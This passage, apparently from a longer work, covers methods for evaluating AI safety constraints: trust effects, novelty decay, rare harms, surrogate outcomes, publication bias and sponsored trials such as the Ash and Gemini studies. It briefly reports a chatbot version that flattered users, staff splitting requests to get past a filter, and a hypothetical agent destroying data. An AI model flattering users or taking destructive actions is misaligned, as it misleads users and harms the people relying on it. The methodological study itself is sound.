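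Misplaced trust matters less if people soon discover their mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with a chatbot. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the chatbot that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, and Jones and colleagues found no real difference in persuasiveness. Programmers get this kind of feedback within minutes when their code fails its tests, but someone who takes poor advice about a pension may not find out for decades.

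More specific information may help where feedback is slow. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review, concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, though the evidence is limited. This suggests that a company announcing a constraint should explain what it covers. A nurse who is told that the assistant checks doses but not allergies has a reason to check allergies herself, but if she is told only that it is safe, she may check neither.

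### Varying the constraint and the announcement separately

Researchers can use a four-group design to separate the effect of a constraint from the effect of hearing about it, just as they could to separate the effect of a tutor's constraint from that of its teachers' notes. Drug trials similarly give some patients a placebo so that everyone has the same expectations but only some get the drug.

The table gives invented results per 100 tasks. The assistant produces 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the constraint blocks 4 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Each right answer that people accept saves 10 minutes, and each wrong one they accept wastes an hour.

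| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, no announcement | 38 | 2 | 40 | 260 |
| Announcement only | 53 | 7 | 60 | 110 |
| Constraint only | 37 | 1 | 38 | 310 |
| Constraint and announcement | 54 | 2 | 56 | 420 |

The announcement alone produces the most use and the least benefit, because people stop checking answers that nothing else checks. The constraint adds 50 minutes when it is unannounced, and announcing it adds another 110. Comparing only the group that had neither with the group that had both would combine these effects into a single gain of 160 minutes.

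The second group is told about a safeguard that doesn't exist. Jones and colleagues warned participants that their study involved some deception and explained it afterwards. That approach is reasonable for quiz questions but not for medical care. A hospital could leave out this group and still learn what the constraint does when it is unannounced and what a truthful announcement adds, but it would not learn how much harm a false assurance does.

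People in the third group may work out that the assistant is constrained when it refuses a request or asks for approval, much as patients can guess from side effects that they are taking the real drug. Researchers should therefore ask participants in every group which safeguards they think the assistant has and how much they trust it.

Randomising the announcement also doesn't quite randomise trust. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes encouragement designs, in which researchers randomise something that shifts a mediator they can't set directly. An announcement can shift trust, but it may also teach people what not to ask, which separately changes how they use the system. And an unannounced constraint can build trust over several weeks as people run into fewer errors. These complications matter to a researcher studying the effect of trust, but a company deciding whether to add a constraint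 and whether to advertise it can use the four results as they are.

Recording right and wrong answers separately is harder in a workplace than in a quiz. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that existing trial frameworks give no guidance on documenting how people accepted or modified an AI's outputs. Researchers can log whether people used, edited or discarded each answer, as Penda could do with clinicians' responses to AI Consult's red alerts. Experts who don't know which group an answer came from can then judge a random sample of the answers. Trust may change as early enthusiasm fades, so the sample should cover the whole trial.

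Researchers should report the number of wrong answers people accept as well as the rate. In the last row of the table, only two wrong answers get past the constraint and people accept both, a rate of 100%. Without the constraint or the announcement, they accept two out of ten, or 20%. The rate makes people in the last row look five times as careless, although two errors reach their work in both cases.

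## Novelty, adaptation and short follow-up

A hospital that tests an AI assistant for eight weeks mostly sees how staff behave while they are getting used to it. Some staff use it a lot because it is new, and others haven't yet learned which requests need a second signature. An accident that happens once a year will probably not happen during the trial. A constraint's effect in the first two months can therefore differ in size, and sometimes in direction, from its effect in the second year.

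### Enthusiasm that fades

A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because something is new and fades as people get used to it. A simple model is

effect at time t = L + A × exp(−t / k)

L is the lasting effect, A is the extra effect at the start, and k sets how slowly the extra effect fades. After k weeks about 37% of it remains, and after 3k weeks about 5%. The average effect over a trial of T weeks is

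L + A × (k / T) × (1 − exp(−T / k))

Suppose an assistant adds 2 tasks a week in the long run, novelty adds another 6 at the start, and k is 3 weeks. The average gain over an eight-week trial would be 2 + 6 × (3/8) × 0.93 = 4.1 tasks a week, about twice the lasting effect. Extending the trial to 26 weeks would bring the average down to 2.7. Ignoring the first four of the eight weeks would bring it down to 2.9 and cost much less than extending the trial, but it would leave less data.

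Interest in AI tools fades. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a study in which Kobiella and colleagues returned to a group of knowledge workers after a year and found they had moved from experimenting with language models to using them selectively. Students' enthusiasm may also have raised the results of the eight-week trial in Sierra Leone.

Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, measured the decline during a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot. The 81 people who completed the trial kept a food diary, and each used one of three versions of the chatbot. The basic version sent fixed messages about the diary, the second used a language model to reword them, and the third added AI counselling about problems such as stress eating.

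| Messages sent per person per week | Week 1 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23.2 | 9.8 |
| Reworded messages | 24.3 | 10.2 |
| Reworded messages and counselling | 27.8 | 13.4 |

Use fell by more than half in every group, even though the researchers gave participants weekly vouchers and doubled their value in the last week. The number of days a week on which people used the chatbot changed much less, and in the counselling group it rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1. The AI features had little or no effect on diet or mood.

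Participants also wanted meal recommendations, which Li and colleagues had left out of all three versions for safety reasons. This constraint may have made people lose interest sooner, but the trial couldn't test that because no group had a chatbot that recommended meals.

### When novelty cancels out

In a comparison of constrained and unconstrained AI, novelty matters only if it differs between the arms. If it fades at the same rate in both, the constraint effect at time t is

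(L_C − L_U) + (A_C − A_U) × exp(−t / k)

When both systems are equally new and exciting, A_C equals A_U and the second term disappears. Something like this happened with the nutrition chatbot. The counselling group sent 4.6 more messages a week than the basic group at the start and 3.6 more at the end, so the gap changed far less than use of either version did.

When a company adds a constraint to a tool that people already know, comparing staff with and without the constraint doesn't cancel out the effect of novelty. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) reports that research on large displays, virtual-reality lessons and other technologies has found novelty effects to be strongest just after a system is introduced or changed. If staff have used an assistant for a year and half of them now get an approval step, only that half has anything new to react to.

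Users' first reaction to a change may also be easy to misread. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft test on the MSN homepage that replaced a button for the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, which looked like a success, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The Microsoft team believes that people clicked because they expected the old website and were confused, and it stopped the test early to avoid annoying them. A new confirmation box on a chatbot could cause a similar burst of activity, and a company that counts messages might mistake it for enthusiasm.

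A company can avoid much of this problem by giving both arms a new version on the same day, with the same redesign and training, and turning the constraint on in only one arm.

### Learning to work with a constraint

Adaptation can also make a constraint look worse than it is. Sadeghi and colleagues call this pattern primacy, meaning that people engage more with a change as they adopt it. In the model, this makes A negative. Suppose an approval step will eventually add 1 task a week by preventing errors, but at first it reduces output by 5 tasks a week because staff don't know which requests need approval or how to word them. L is then 1 and A is −6. If k is again 3 weeks, the approval step starts to increase output in the sixth week. The average effect over an eight-week trial is still −1.1 tasks a week, and the trial would have to run for about 18 weeks before the average turned positive.

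People often need time to benefit fully from an AI system. AI Consult, the tool that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi, had a larger effect after an induction period. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people used a chatbot over several sessions, and every group came to see it as more competent and useful. Those are impressions, but they suggest that a first session can understate how satisfied people will be later.

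Users may also appear to adapt because the unhappy ones have left. *To be Tough or Soft* (2020) examined a website that blocked visitors who used ad blockers until they allowed its ads. The harm to engagement was greatest in the first 20 days and shrank over the next 20, which the study attributes to people getting used to the restriction. But the analysis covered only visits by people who had allowed the ads, and those who refused probably never came back. Researchers therefore need to follow everyone who encountered the constraint.

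Plotting the effect against the number of days each person has used a system creates a similar problem. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that the people with the most days of use are likely to be the most loyal users, who may have reacted differently from the start.

### Measuring what users have learned

The standard method for separating adaptation from other changes over time comes from Google's search advertising. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether seeing more or worse ads makes people less willing to click on ads in future. Showing different ads to two random groups for months would not isolate this effect, because the gap between the groups would also change with the season and every update to the search engine.

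The first solution was a post-period, in which Google gave both groups the same ads again after the experiment. Any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what people had experienced earlier, but researchers learn nothing this way until the experiment ends.

To track the learning as it happened, the team drew a new group each day from users who normally saw the old ads, and showed them the new ads for that day only. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same ads, so a difference between them showed how months of exposure had changed people's behaviour. In ten such comparisons, the learning roughly followed exponential curves, as in the novelty model.

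Hohnhold and O'Brien's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) reports that what people learned depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on before. The results persuaded Google to cut ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business, whereas a short test might have favoured more ads.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a simpler version with three groups, one of which switches halfway through. The table applies it to an approval step, with invented figures for tasks finished per week.

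| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Off: 20 | Off: 21 |
| Group 2 | On: 16 | On: 20 |
| Group 3 | Off: 20 | On: 18 |

In the second month, groups 2 and 3 both have the approval step, but group 2 has had a month to get used to it. The effect of that experience is 20 − 18 = 2 tasks. The step has also become easier for newcomers, who lose 3 tasks instead of 4, perhaps because managers are answering requests faster. Without group 3, a researcher would see the loss shrink from 4 tasks to 1 and attribute the whole improvement to learning.

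Sadeghi and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with the two-group calculation, which is easier to run and detects learning with fewer users. They acknowledge that it can count other changes over time as learning, but think errors large enough to matter are rare in Microsoft's experiments.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group stopped using AI for two weeks and then resumed. Two weeks after resuming, this group was still using AI less than the control group and was still less lonely. Differences in psychological needs had also appeared that had not been visible when the break ended. The experiment compared AI with no AI, but a partial restriction could also have delayed effects, and a trial that ended with the restriction would miss them.

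### How often the direction changes

Companies that run thousands of online experiments have found that short tests usually show the correct direction of an effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities who met at a workshop. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. The experts agreed that novelty often changes the size of an effect but disagreed about how often it would change a decision. The paper cites an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months in 95% of cases.

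The experts named a few kinds of change whose effects are more likely to reverse direction. The closest to a safety constraint is a change to the signals platforms use to judge content quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples.

| | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality filters for a random group | Activity higher after 1 month (posts seen up about 0.4%) | Activity lower after 2 years |
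| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after 3 months |

In both cases, the filter would have looked like a drawback in a short test, although people eventually used the platform more with it. At Facebook, the filters against clickbait and against pages built to carry ads had the largest effects.

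These examples are about activity, which is only a proxy for benefit, and about feeds rather than assistants. They are also a selected sample. Sigerson and colleagues think published work overstates how common reversals are because reversals make interesting stories. But they warn that systematic evidence is scarce, since long experiments are expensive and companies reserve them for their most important changes.

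### Harms too rare to appear

Some harms are so rare that a trial may contain none. If harm occurs independently in each case with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a study that finds no harm in n cases has a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the risk. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without harm | Highest risk compatible with the data |
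|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A clinic that has used an AI assistant for 2,000 visits without an accident could still have an accident rate of one in every 667 visits, or about one a week if it sees 100 patients a day. Its record therefore doesn't show that a safeguard is unnecessary.

The bound covers only harm that would have appeared by the end of the follow-up. If a wrong prescription damages the kidneys after six months, following 30,000 patients for two weeks provides almost no information about that damage, and adding more patients wouldn't help.

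A short study can show a constraint's everyday drawbacks but miss its benefit if the harms it prevents are rare. Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's databases, and a constraint requires a person to approve each job, which takes one minute. Without approval, one job in 5,000 destroys data that staff need 200 hours to rebuild. That loss averages 2.4 minutes per job, so requiring approval saves a net 1.4 minutes per job. The company tests the constraint on 2,000 jobs with approval and 2,000 without.

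| Accidents without approval | Probability | Apparent saving per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | −1 minute |
| One | 27% | +5 minutes |
| Two or more | 6% | +11 minutes or more |

The average over many such trials would be correct, but no single trial would show a saving of 1.4 minutes. Two thirds would show only the lost minute, and most of the others would overstate the saving more than threefold. A company that publicised its study because of one dramatic accident would have very weak evidence. It would do better to measure the lost minute directly and estimate the accident rate from a much larger set of records, including those of other companies that use the same agent.

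### Costs that build up slowly

Short trials can also make a constraint look better than it is. Staff may take weeks to discover that splitting a request in two gets it past a filter, or to start approving everything without reading it.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI system that plans radiation treatment for cancer patients. Specialists at a North American hospital group reviewed the AI's plans and could adjust them. At first the system seemed successful, as planning was 15% faster and staff were more confident. After a few months, some specialists reported that their intuition was "rusting". One admitted to approving plans too quickly, and another accepted suggestions without knowing the reason for them. A human check that works in the first month may therefore offer much less protection by the tenth month.

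The study followed 42 people through interviews, workshops and sessions in which they thought aloud as they worked. It recorded what specialists noticed about themselves but didn't measure how many errors they missed or compare them with colleagues who worked without AI.

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious areas, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why other researchers dispute that the doctors had lost skill. The patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

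If AI erodes skill, a rule that doctors must do every fifth examination without it could help them keep in practice. An eight-week trial would show the cancers that doctors missed in those examinations but not the benefit to their skill. But a constraint that makes people trust an AI more could lead them to rely on it more and lose skill faster. To detect either effect, researchers would have to test people without AI at the start and again several months later.

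Results can change within a week. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then tested them without it. Those who had used AI did better, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. These two kinds of student may have differed in other ways, but a test on the same day could still understate the value of a constraint that stops an AI from writing students' essays.

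Long studies lose many participants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. By then, 108 had stopped using it. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and continued engagement was associated with slightly lower well-being. More engaged users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of this link. The second survey measured engagement, social contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have led people to use the chatbot, rather than chatbot use making them unhappy. The study can't show whether a constraint such as a daily time limit would help, but any trial of one would probably need to last for months.

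### Predicting late results from early ones

When researchers can't wait for the final result, they can use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that predicts it. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measures into one prediction. The method needs an experiment to show how the treatment changes the early measures, and a separate set of records to show how those measures relate to the final result.

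Suppose a school tests a tutor that withholds answers and wants to know how it will affect end-of-year exam marks. The invented figures below combine the one-month results with past pupils' records.

| Early measure | Effect of the constraint | Exam marks per unit, from past pupils | Predicted effect on exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test without AI | +4 points | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Practice per week | −1 hour | 1.5 | −1.5 |
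| Total | | | +0.5 |

The prediction depends on surrogacy, the assumption that the treatment affects the final result only through the early measures, with no direct effect. If withholding answers also teaches pupils to check their own work, which adds 3 marks by the end of the year without affecting the first month's test, the true effect is +3.5. If it instead makes them dislike maths, which lowers their exam result by 3 marks, the true effect is −2.5. Researchers can't detect either error from the two datasets, because the experiment has no exam marks and the past pupils never used the tutor.

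Athey and colleagues also require the two sets of data to be comparable. Past pupils practised without AI, and an hour of practice may have taught them more than an hour with a chatbot would. If an hour with the tutor adds only 0.5 marks, losing that hour matters less and the predicted effect rises to +1.5.

The method can work well when the early measures capture most of what matters for the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California that had tracked people for nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, using records from three other locations. The predicted effect on employment was close to the measured long-term effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

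Sigerson and colleagues warn that the narrow intervals account for chance but not for failures of the assumptions. They describe a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora in which predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Another problem is that job training ends, whereas a safety constraint usually stays in place. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that researchers often use surrogates to predict the long-term effects of short treatments. A constraint that keeps acting after the early measurements can affect the final result in ways those measurements could not have captured.

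Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a simple early version of the final measure is often hard to beat, and that companies still need some long experiments to check their predictions.

### Two years of breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, followed women long enough for researchers to judge both workload and safety. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists and determined whether one or two of them should read each mammogram.

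*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a paper by an expert panel, reports that AI support had early benefits, cutting the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raising the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. But finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening is safer, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm and the software might still miss dangerous ones.

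The trial's primary outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
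| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening narrowly met the researchers' non-inferiority margin of 20%. The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, which are so rare that only about 175 occurred among more than 100,000 women.

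The share of cancers found by screening rose significantly, mostly because screening detected more cancers. With 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000, the share would have reached 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. The expert panel thinks the extra detection is a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI compares AI-supported reading with standard reading, so it doesn't measure the effect of a constraint. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. To measure what that human check contributes, researchers would need a third group in which the software cleared the lowest-risk mammograms alone, and they would again have to wait two years to count the interval cancers.

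A chatbot company may replace its model several times during a two-year trial. It can still run the trial by giving each new model to both arms and keeping the constraint switched off for a small random group, as Facebook did with its quality filters. The result would be an average over several models, so the company should also report the effect for each one. Otherwise, a constraint that helped with the first model but not with the latest could still appear useful.

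## What gets reported

Suppose 40 companies each run a flawless trial of the same safety filter, which has no effect on usefulness. On average, one will find a statistically significant benefit by chance, and another a significant loss. If only the company that found a benefit publishes, readers will wrongly conclude that the filter helps, even though the report is honest. This is publication bias, the distortion that arises when a study's result affects whether it is published.

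### How selection changes the average

Let each trial have a standard error of 2 points, and let companies publish only significant positive results. An estimate then has to exceed 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 points to appear in print. If μ is the true effect, s is the standard error and z = 1.96 − μ/s, the average published estimate is

μ + s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the proportion of the area under the curve to the left of z. When the true effect is zero, the average published effect is 2 × 0.0584 / 0.025 = 4.7 points.

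| True effect | Share of trials published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.15% | +4.5 |
| 0 | 2.5% | +4.7 |
| +2 | 17% | +5.0 |
| +6 | 85% | +6.5 |

The published average is almost the same whether the filter does harm, does nothing or does a little good, but the number of unpublished trials differs. This problem nearly disappears when the true effect is large compared with the standard error, because most trials then detect it. Conversely, if only significant losses are published, a filter that has no effect will seem to reduce usefulness by 4.7 points.

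### Looking for missing studies

Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance. If nonsignificant results stay unpublished, published small studies will tend to show larger effects than large ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies that compared university students with and without generative AI. Students with AI did 0.499 standard deviations better on average (interval 0.372 to 0.627). The team found "no clear evidence of publication bias". Egger's test was not significant across all 132 reported effects (p = 0.13) or with one combined effect per study (p = 0.48).

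Other reviews reached similar conclusions about publication bias. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found no sign of it in its learning results, although the average effect was much smaller (0.06 to 0.21, depending on which study the researchers left out). *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which covers mathematics, put the probability of publication bias at 27%.

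These findings are mildly reassuring. But in the review by Fan and colleagues, smaller studies showed somewhat larger effects, and the result could be compatible with either no bias or a good deal of it. Egger's test also can't detect bias when all the studies are about the same size, as in the safety filter example. Fan and colleagues searched four academic databases, which don't include trials that companies kept private. All 36 studies compared AI with no AI, so they don't show whether trials of constraints go unreported.

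A meta-analysis can also contain errors unrelated to missing studies. 404 Media reported in *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* that a Nature Portfolio journal had retracted a meta-analysis that credited ChatGPT with improving students' learning. According to Government Technology, the journal cited only "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis". The paper had suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in education, and had been out for almost a year when it was retracted.

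### The winner's curse

A single company can create a similar distortion by testing several options and reporting the best. Suppose it tries three equally good versions of a chatbot, and each test has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The version with the highest score will on average look 2.5 points better than it is. This is the winner's curse, in which a result chosen because it was the largest tends to overstate the true effect. If the company repeats the exercise eight times and compounds the gains, it will report an improvement of about 22% when nothing has changed.

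In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe a real series of eight rounds and correct for this error. Most of the team works at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. SAGE is a system of AI agents that looks for problems in past conversations and rewrites Ash's standing instructions. In each round, clinicians reviewed the new versions, and the company gave one to three of them to randomly chosen users for about 48 hours while other users kept the current version.

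Slingshot excluded any candidate that did worse on automated checks for safety violations or sycophancy. It then adopted the remaining candidate with the largest increase in the share of users who returned the next day. In round 3, no candidate beat the current version, so the company kept it.

| Round | Measured gain in next-day return | Standard error | Corrected gain | Probability that the new version was better |
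|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.9% | 5.0 | +1.6% | 88% |
| 2 | +2.5% | 2.7 | +1.5% | 82% |
| 3 | none adopted | | 0 | |
| 4 | +1.5% | 4.5 | +1.1% | 63% |
| 5 | +5.1% | 2.4 | +2.6% | 98% |
| 6 | +1.8% | 2.4 | +1.3% | 77% |
| 7 | +3.1% | 2.2 | +1.9% | 92% |
| 8 | +6.5% | 3.1 | +2.5% | 98% |
| All rounds, multiplied | +29.4% | | +13.2% | |

Only rounds 5 and 8 passed the study's threshold of 95% on their own. The correction pulls each measured gain y towards the average effect of all 19 candidates that the company tested, including the losers:

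corrected gain = μ + b × (y − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Zhu and colleagues estimated μ, the average true effect, at 1.02% and τ, the spread of true effects, at 1.88%. In round 1, the standard error of the measured gain, s, was 5.0, so the shrinkage factor b is 0.12 and the measured gain of 5.91% shrinks to 1.02 + 0.12 × (5.91 − 1.02) = 1.6%. Round 5 had a smaller measured gain but a more precise test, so its gain shrinks by a smaller proportion.

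The corrected total has an interval from 4.4% to 22.7%, and a separate simulation of the selection process gave 11.1%. Zhu and colleagues deserve credit for putting the corrected figure in their introduction and explaining why the larger figure of 29.4% was wrong. A company with a product to promote could have published only the larger one. They also acknowledge that their interval is slightly too narrow.

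Keeping a small group of users on the original instructions throughout would have measured the total gain directly. Slingshot has a policy against this because it won't keep people on a version it firmly believes is worse. The total therefore comes from multiplying two-day gains, some of which may have faded.

### What the Ash tests say about safety

More users came back during this study, but it can't show whether the safety checks raised retention, because the company applied them in every round. Within a single round, the checks can't have raised the measured gain, because they only remove candidates, and the best remaining candidate can't score higher than the best of the full group.

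The checks might still help over a longer period. In round 4, they excluded a version whose replies were sycophantic 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the current version. If users tire of flattery after a few weeks, excluding that version kept people who would otherwise have left. Slingshot could investigate this without exposing anyone else to the rejected version. It could compare later return rates for the users who had that version for those two days and the users randomly assigned to the other versions. But the rejected version was also meant to be briefer, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of flattery.

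Round 5 is more relevant to the constraint effect. Zhu and colleagues label its change "Honest over agreeable", and it had the largest corrected gain of the series. If the new instructions mainly stopped Ash from flattering people, then a constraint increased next-day return in a randomised comparison. This evidence is only suggestive, because the new version may have included other changes and people can return without getting better. The team chose next-day return partly because it needs no survey, and cites evidence that heavier users of Ash improve more on a depression questionnaire. But people who are improving may also be more inclined to keep using Ash.

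### Who runs the studies

Companies often study what they sell. OpenAI has studied its instruction training, its safe-completions and the update that made its model flatter users, and Anthropic has studied its prompting, harmlessness training and classifiers. Google tested its AI tutors in Sierra Leone and, with Eedi, in Britain. OpenAI and Penda studied the AI Consult tool, EY studied the kind of AI governance its consultants advise on, and Slingshot studied its own chatbot.

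The best evidence on how sponsorship affects research comes from medicine. In a Cochrane review of drug and device studies, Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of their methods. Companies may fund trials mainly when they expect a product to work, but even when a trial's methods are sound, they can also choose a weak comparison or a flattering outcome, or leave the trial unpublished. Sponsorship could have a stronger effect in AI, where a company can run dozens of tests a month and write up only one.

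*Teaching with Gemini* reports on the Sierra Leone trial, a collaboration led by Google. Fab AI led the evaluation, and a separate firm, Oxford MeasurEd, designed the tests and scored them without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini. These safeguards protect the measurement of C − N, but they have no bearing on the decision to leave out classrooms with ordinary Gemini.

Only the company that runs a chatbot can switch off its filter for a random group of users or log what the filter would have refused, so readers who skip company studies would miss some of the most informative experiments.

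Other people gain from reports that safety constraints make AI less useful. A company can cite them against a proposed law, and a developer with few safeguards can cite them to win customers. Researchers who have invented a way to reduce the alignment tax have a reason to show that ordinary safety training imposes a large one. Even a company that sells safeguards may be most frank about the old version's drawbacks when it has a replacement to announce. A reader should therefore ask what the people behind a study stood to gain from its result, whether or not the result favors safety constraints.

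### What a registry entry reveals

Researchers can limit selective reporting by registering a trial, which means publishing its design before the results are known. Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga registered the Sierra Leone trial with the American Economic Association on 18 September 2025, before lessons began on 6 October (*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, 2025). The registry keeps old versions of each entry, so anyone can see what changed.

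| | September 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 81 planned | 48 "planned" | 48 |
| Students | about 4,000 | about 2,000 | 1,637 at the final test |
| Grade 7 and grade 8 classrooms | 44 and 37 | 16 and 32 | |
| Smallest effect the trial could reliably detect | 0.203 SD | 0.257 SD | |

The trial lost 33 of its planned classrooms, 28 of them in grade 7. The registry entry gives no reason. According to the technical report, Gemini was open only to students aged 13 or over, so the team excluded classrooms with many younger children where schools had no room to move them.

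This matters because the estimated effect was slightly negative in grade 7 and about +0.35 in grade 8. Weighting those effects by the number of classrooms gives an average of 0.21 for the 48 classrooms in the trial and 0.12 for the 81 in the original plan. The team made the exclusions before assigning classrooms, so it could not have based them on the results. The grade 7 estimate comes from only 16 classrooms, but a ministry that wants to use Gemini in both grades should probably expect less than the headline gain.

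The team replaced the planned numbers and uploaded a new analysis plan on 27 January 2026, almost seven weeks after data collection ended. In the plan, Fab AI states that it finalised the analysis before it had access to the final test data. That may well be true, but the registry can't confirm it, because it doesn't record when someone first opens a dataset.

The plan also helps readers check the published results. Fab AI specified two main estimates to interpret together, one using every student who took the final test and one adjusting for earlier scores. The technical report's abstract gives only the adjusted estimate, which is statistically significant. The estimate using every student who took the final test is not significant and appears in an appendix. Featuring the adjusted estimate is defensible because Fab AI called it the primary analysis. The team also disclosed that it had dropped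 a planned analysis of five areas of mathematics because the test had too few questions on each.

Registry entries can be wrong. In the AEA RCT Registry (2026), the team incorrectly answered "No" when asked whether dropout was related to treatment. Its own report shows that 93.3% of students in the Gemini classrooms stayed to the end, compared with 90.7% in the others, a statistically significant difference after adjustment. The gap is too small to explain much of the gain.

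As of May 2026, the team had not made its data available, either publicly or on request. Fab AI had promised to publish its analysis code, but the registry listed no program files. Privacy is a good reason to restrict data on children, but code rarely contains such data. Open data lets outsiders do work that the original researchers didn't. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), for example, reanalyses a dataset that another team had made public, and its own code is public too.

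Registration may be most useful for showing that a trial exists. Fab AI and Google ran a larger trial of Guided Learning at City Montessori School in India. Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered it separately under a similar title, with 100 classrooms, about 4,150 students and lessons due to end on 20 February 2026. On 28 January, under the heading "Proof from the classroom", Google's *Powering India’s Next Generation with the Science of Learning* (2026) reported that students had sought understanding in nearly three quarters of their conversations. This figure describes how students used Gemini and doesn't show whether they learned more.

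The India registration, last updated on 29 January, contains no results. Delays are normal and aren't evidence of suppression, and Google has committed to releasing a report on each trial in the series. If it does, readers can average the trials instead of relying on the most favourable one. Averaging would matter a lot if the true effect is small. With the Sierra Leone trial's standard error of 0.115, an estimate has to exceed about 0.225 to be significant, so if the true gain were 0.10, the significant estimates would average 0.28.

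### Titles and summaries

Many people read only a study's headline, which often overstates the results. Eedi announced that AI tutoring with human review "outperforms" human tutors. But Eedi also wrote that the two were equally good at helping students fix a mistake immediately and at resolving the misunderstanding behind it (95.4% against 94.9%). Students tutored by the AI did better on the first question of the next unit, but the interval for the difference included zero.

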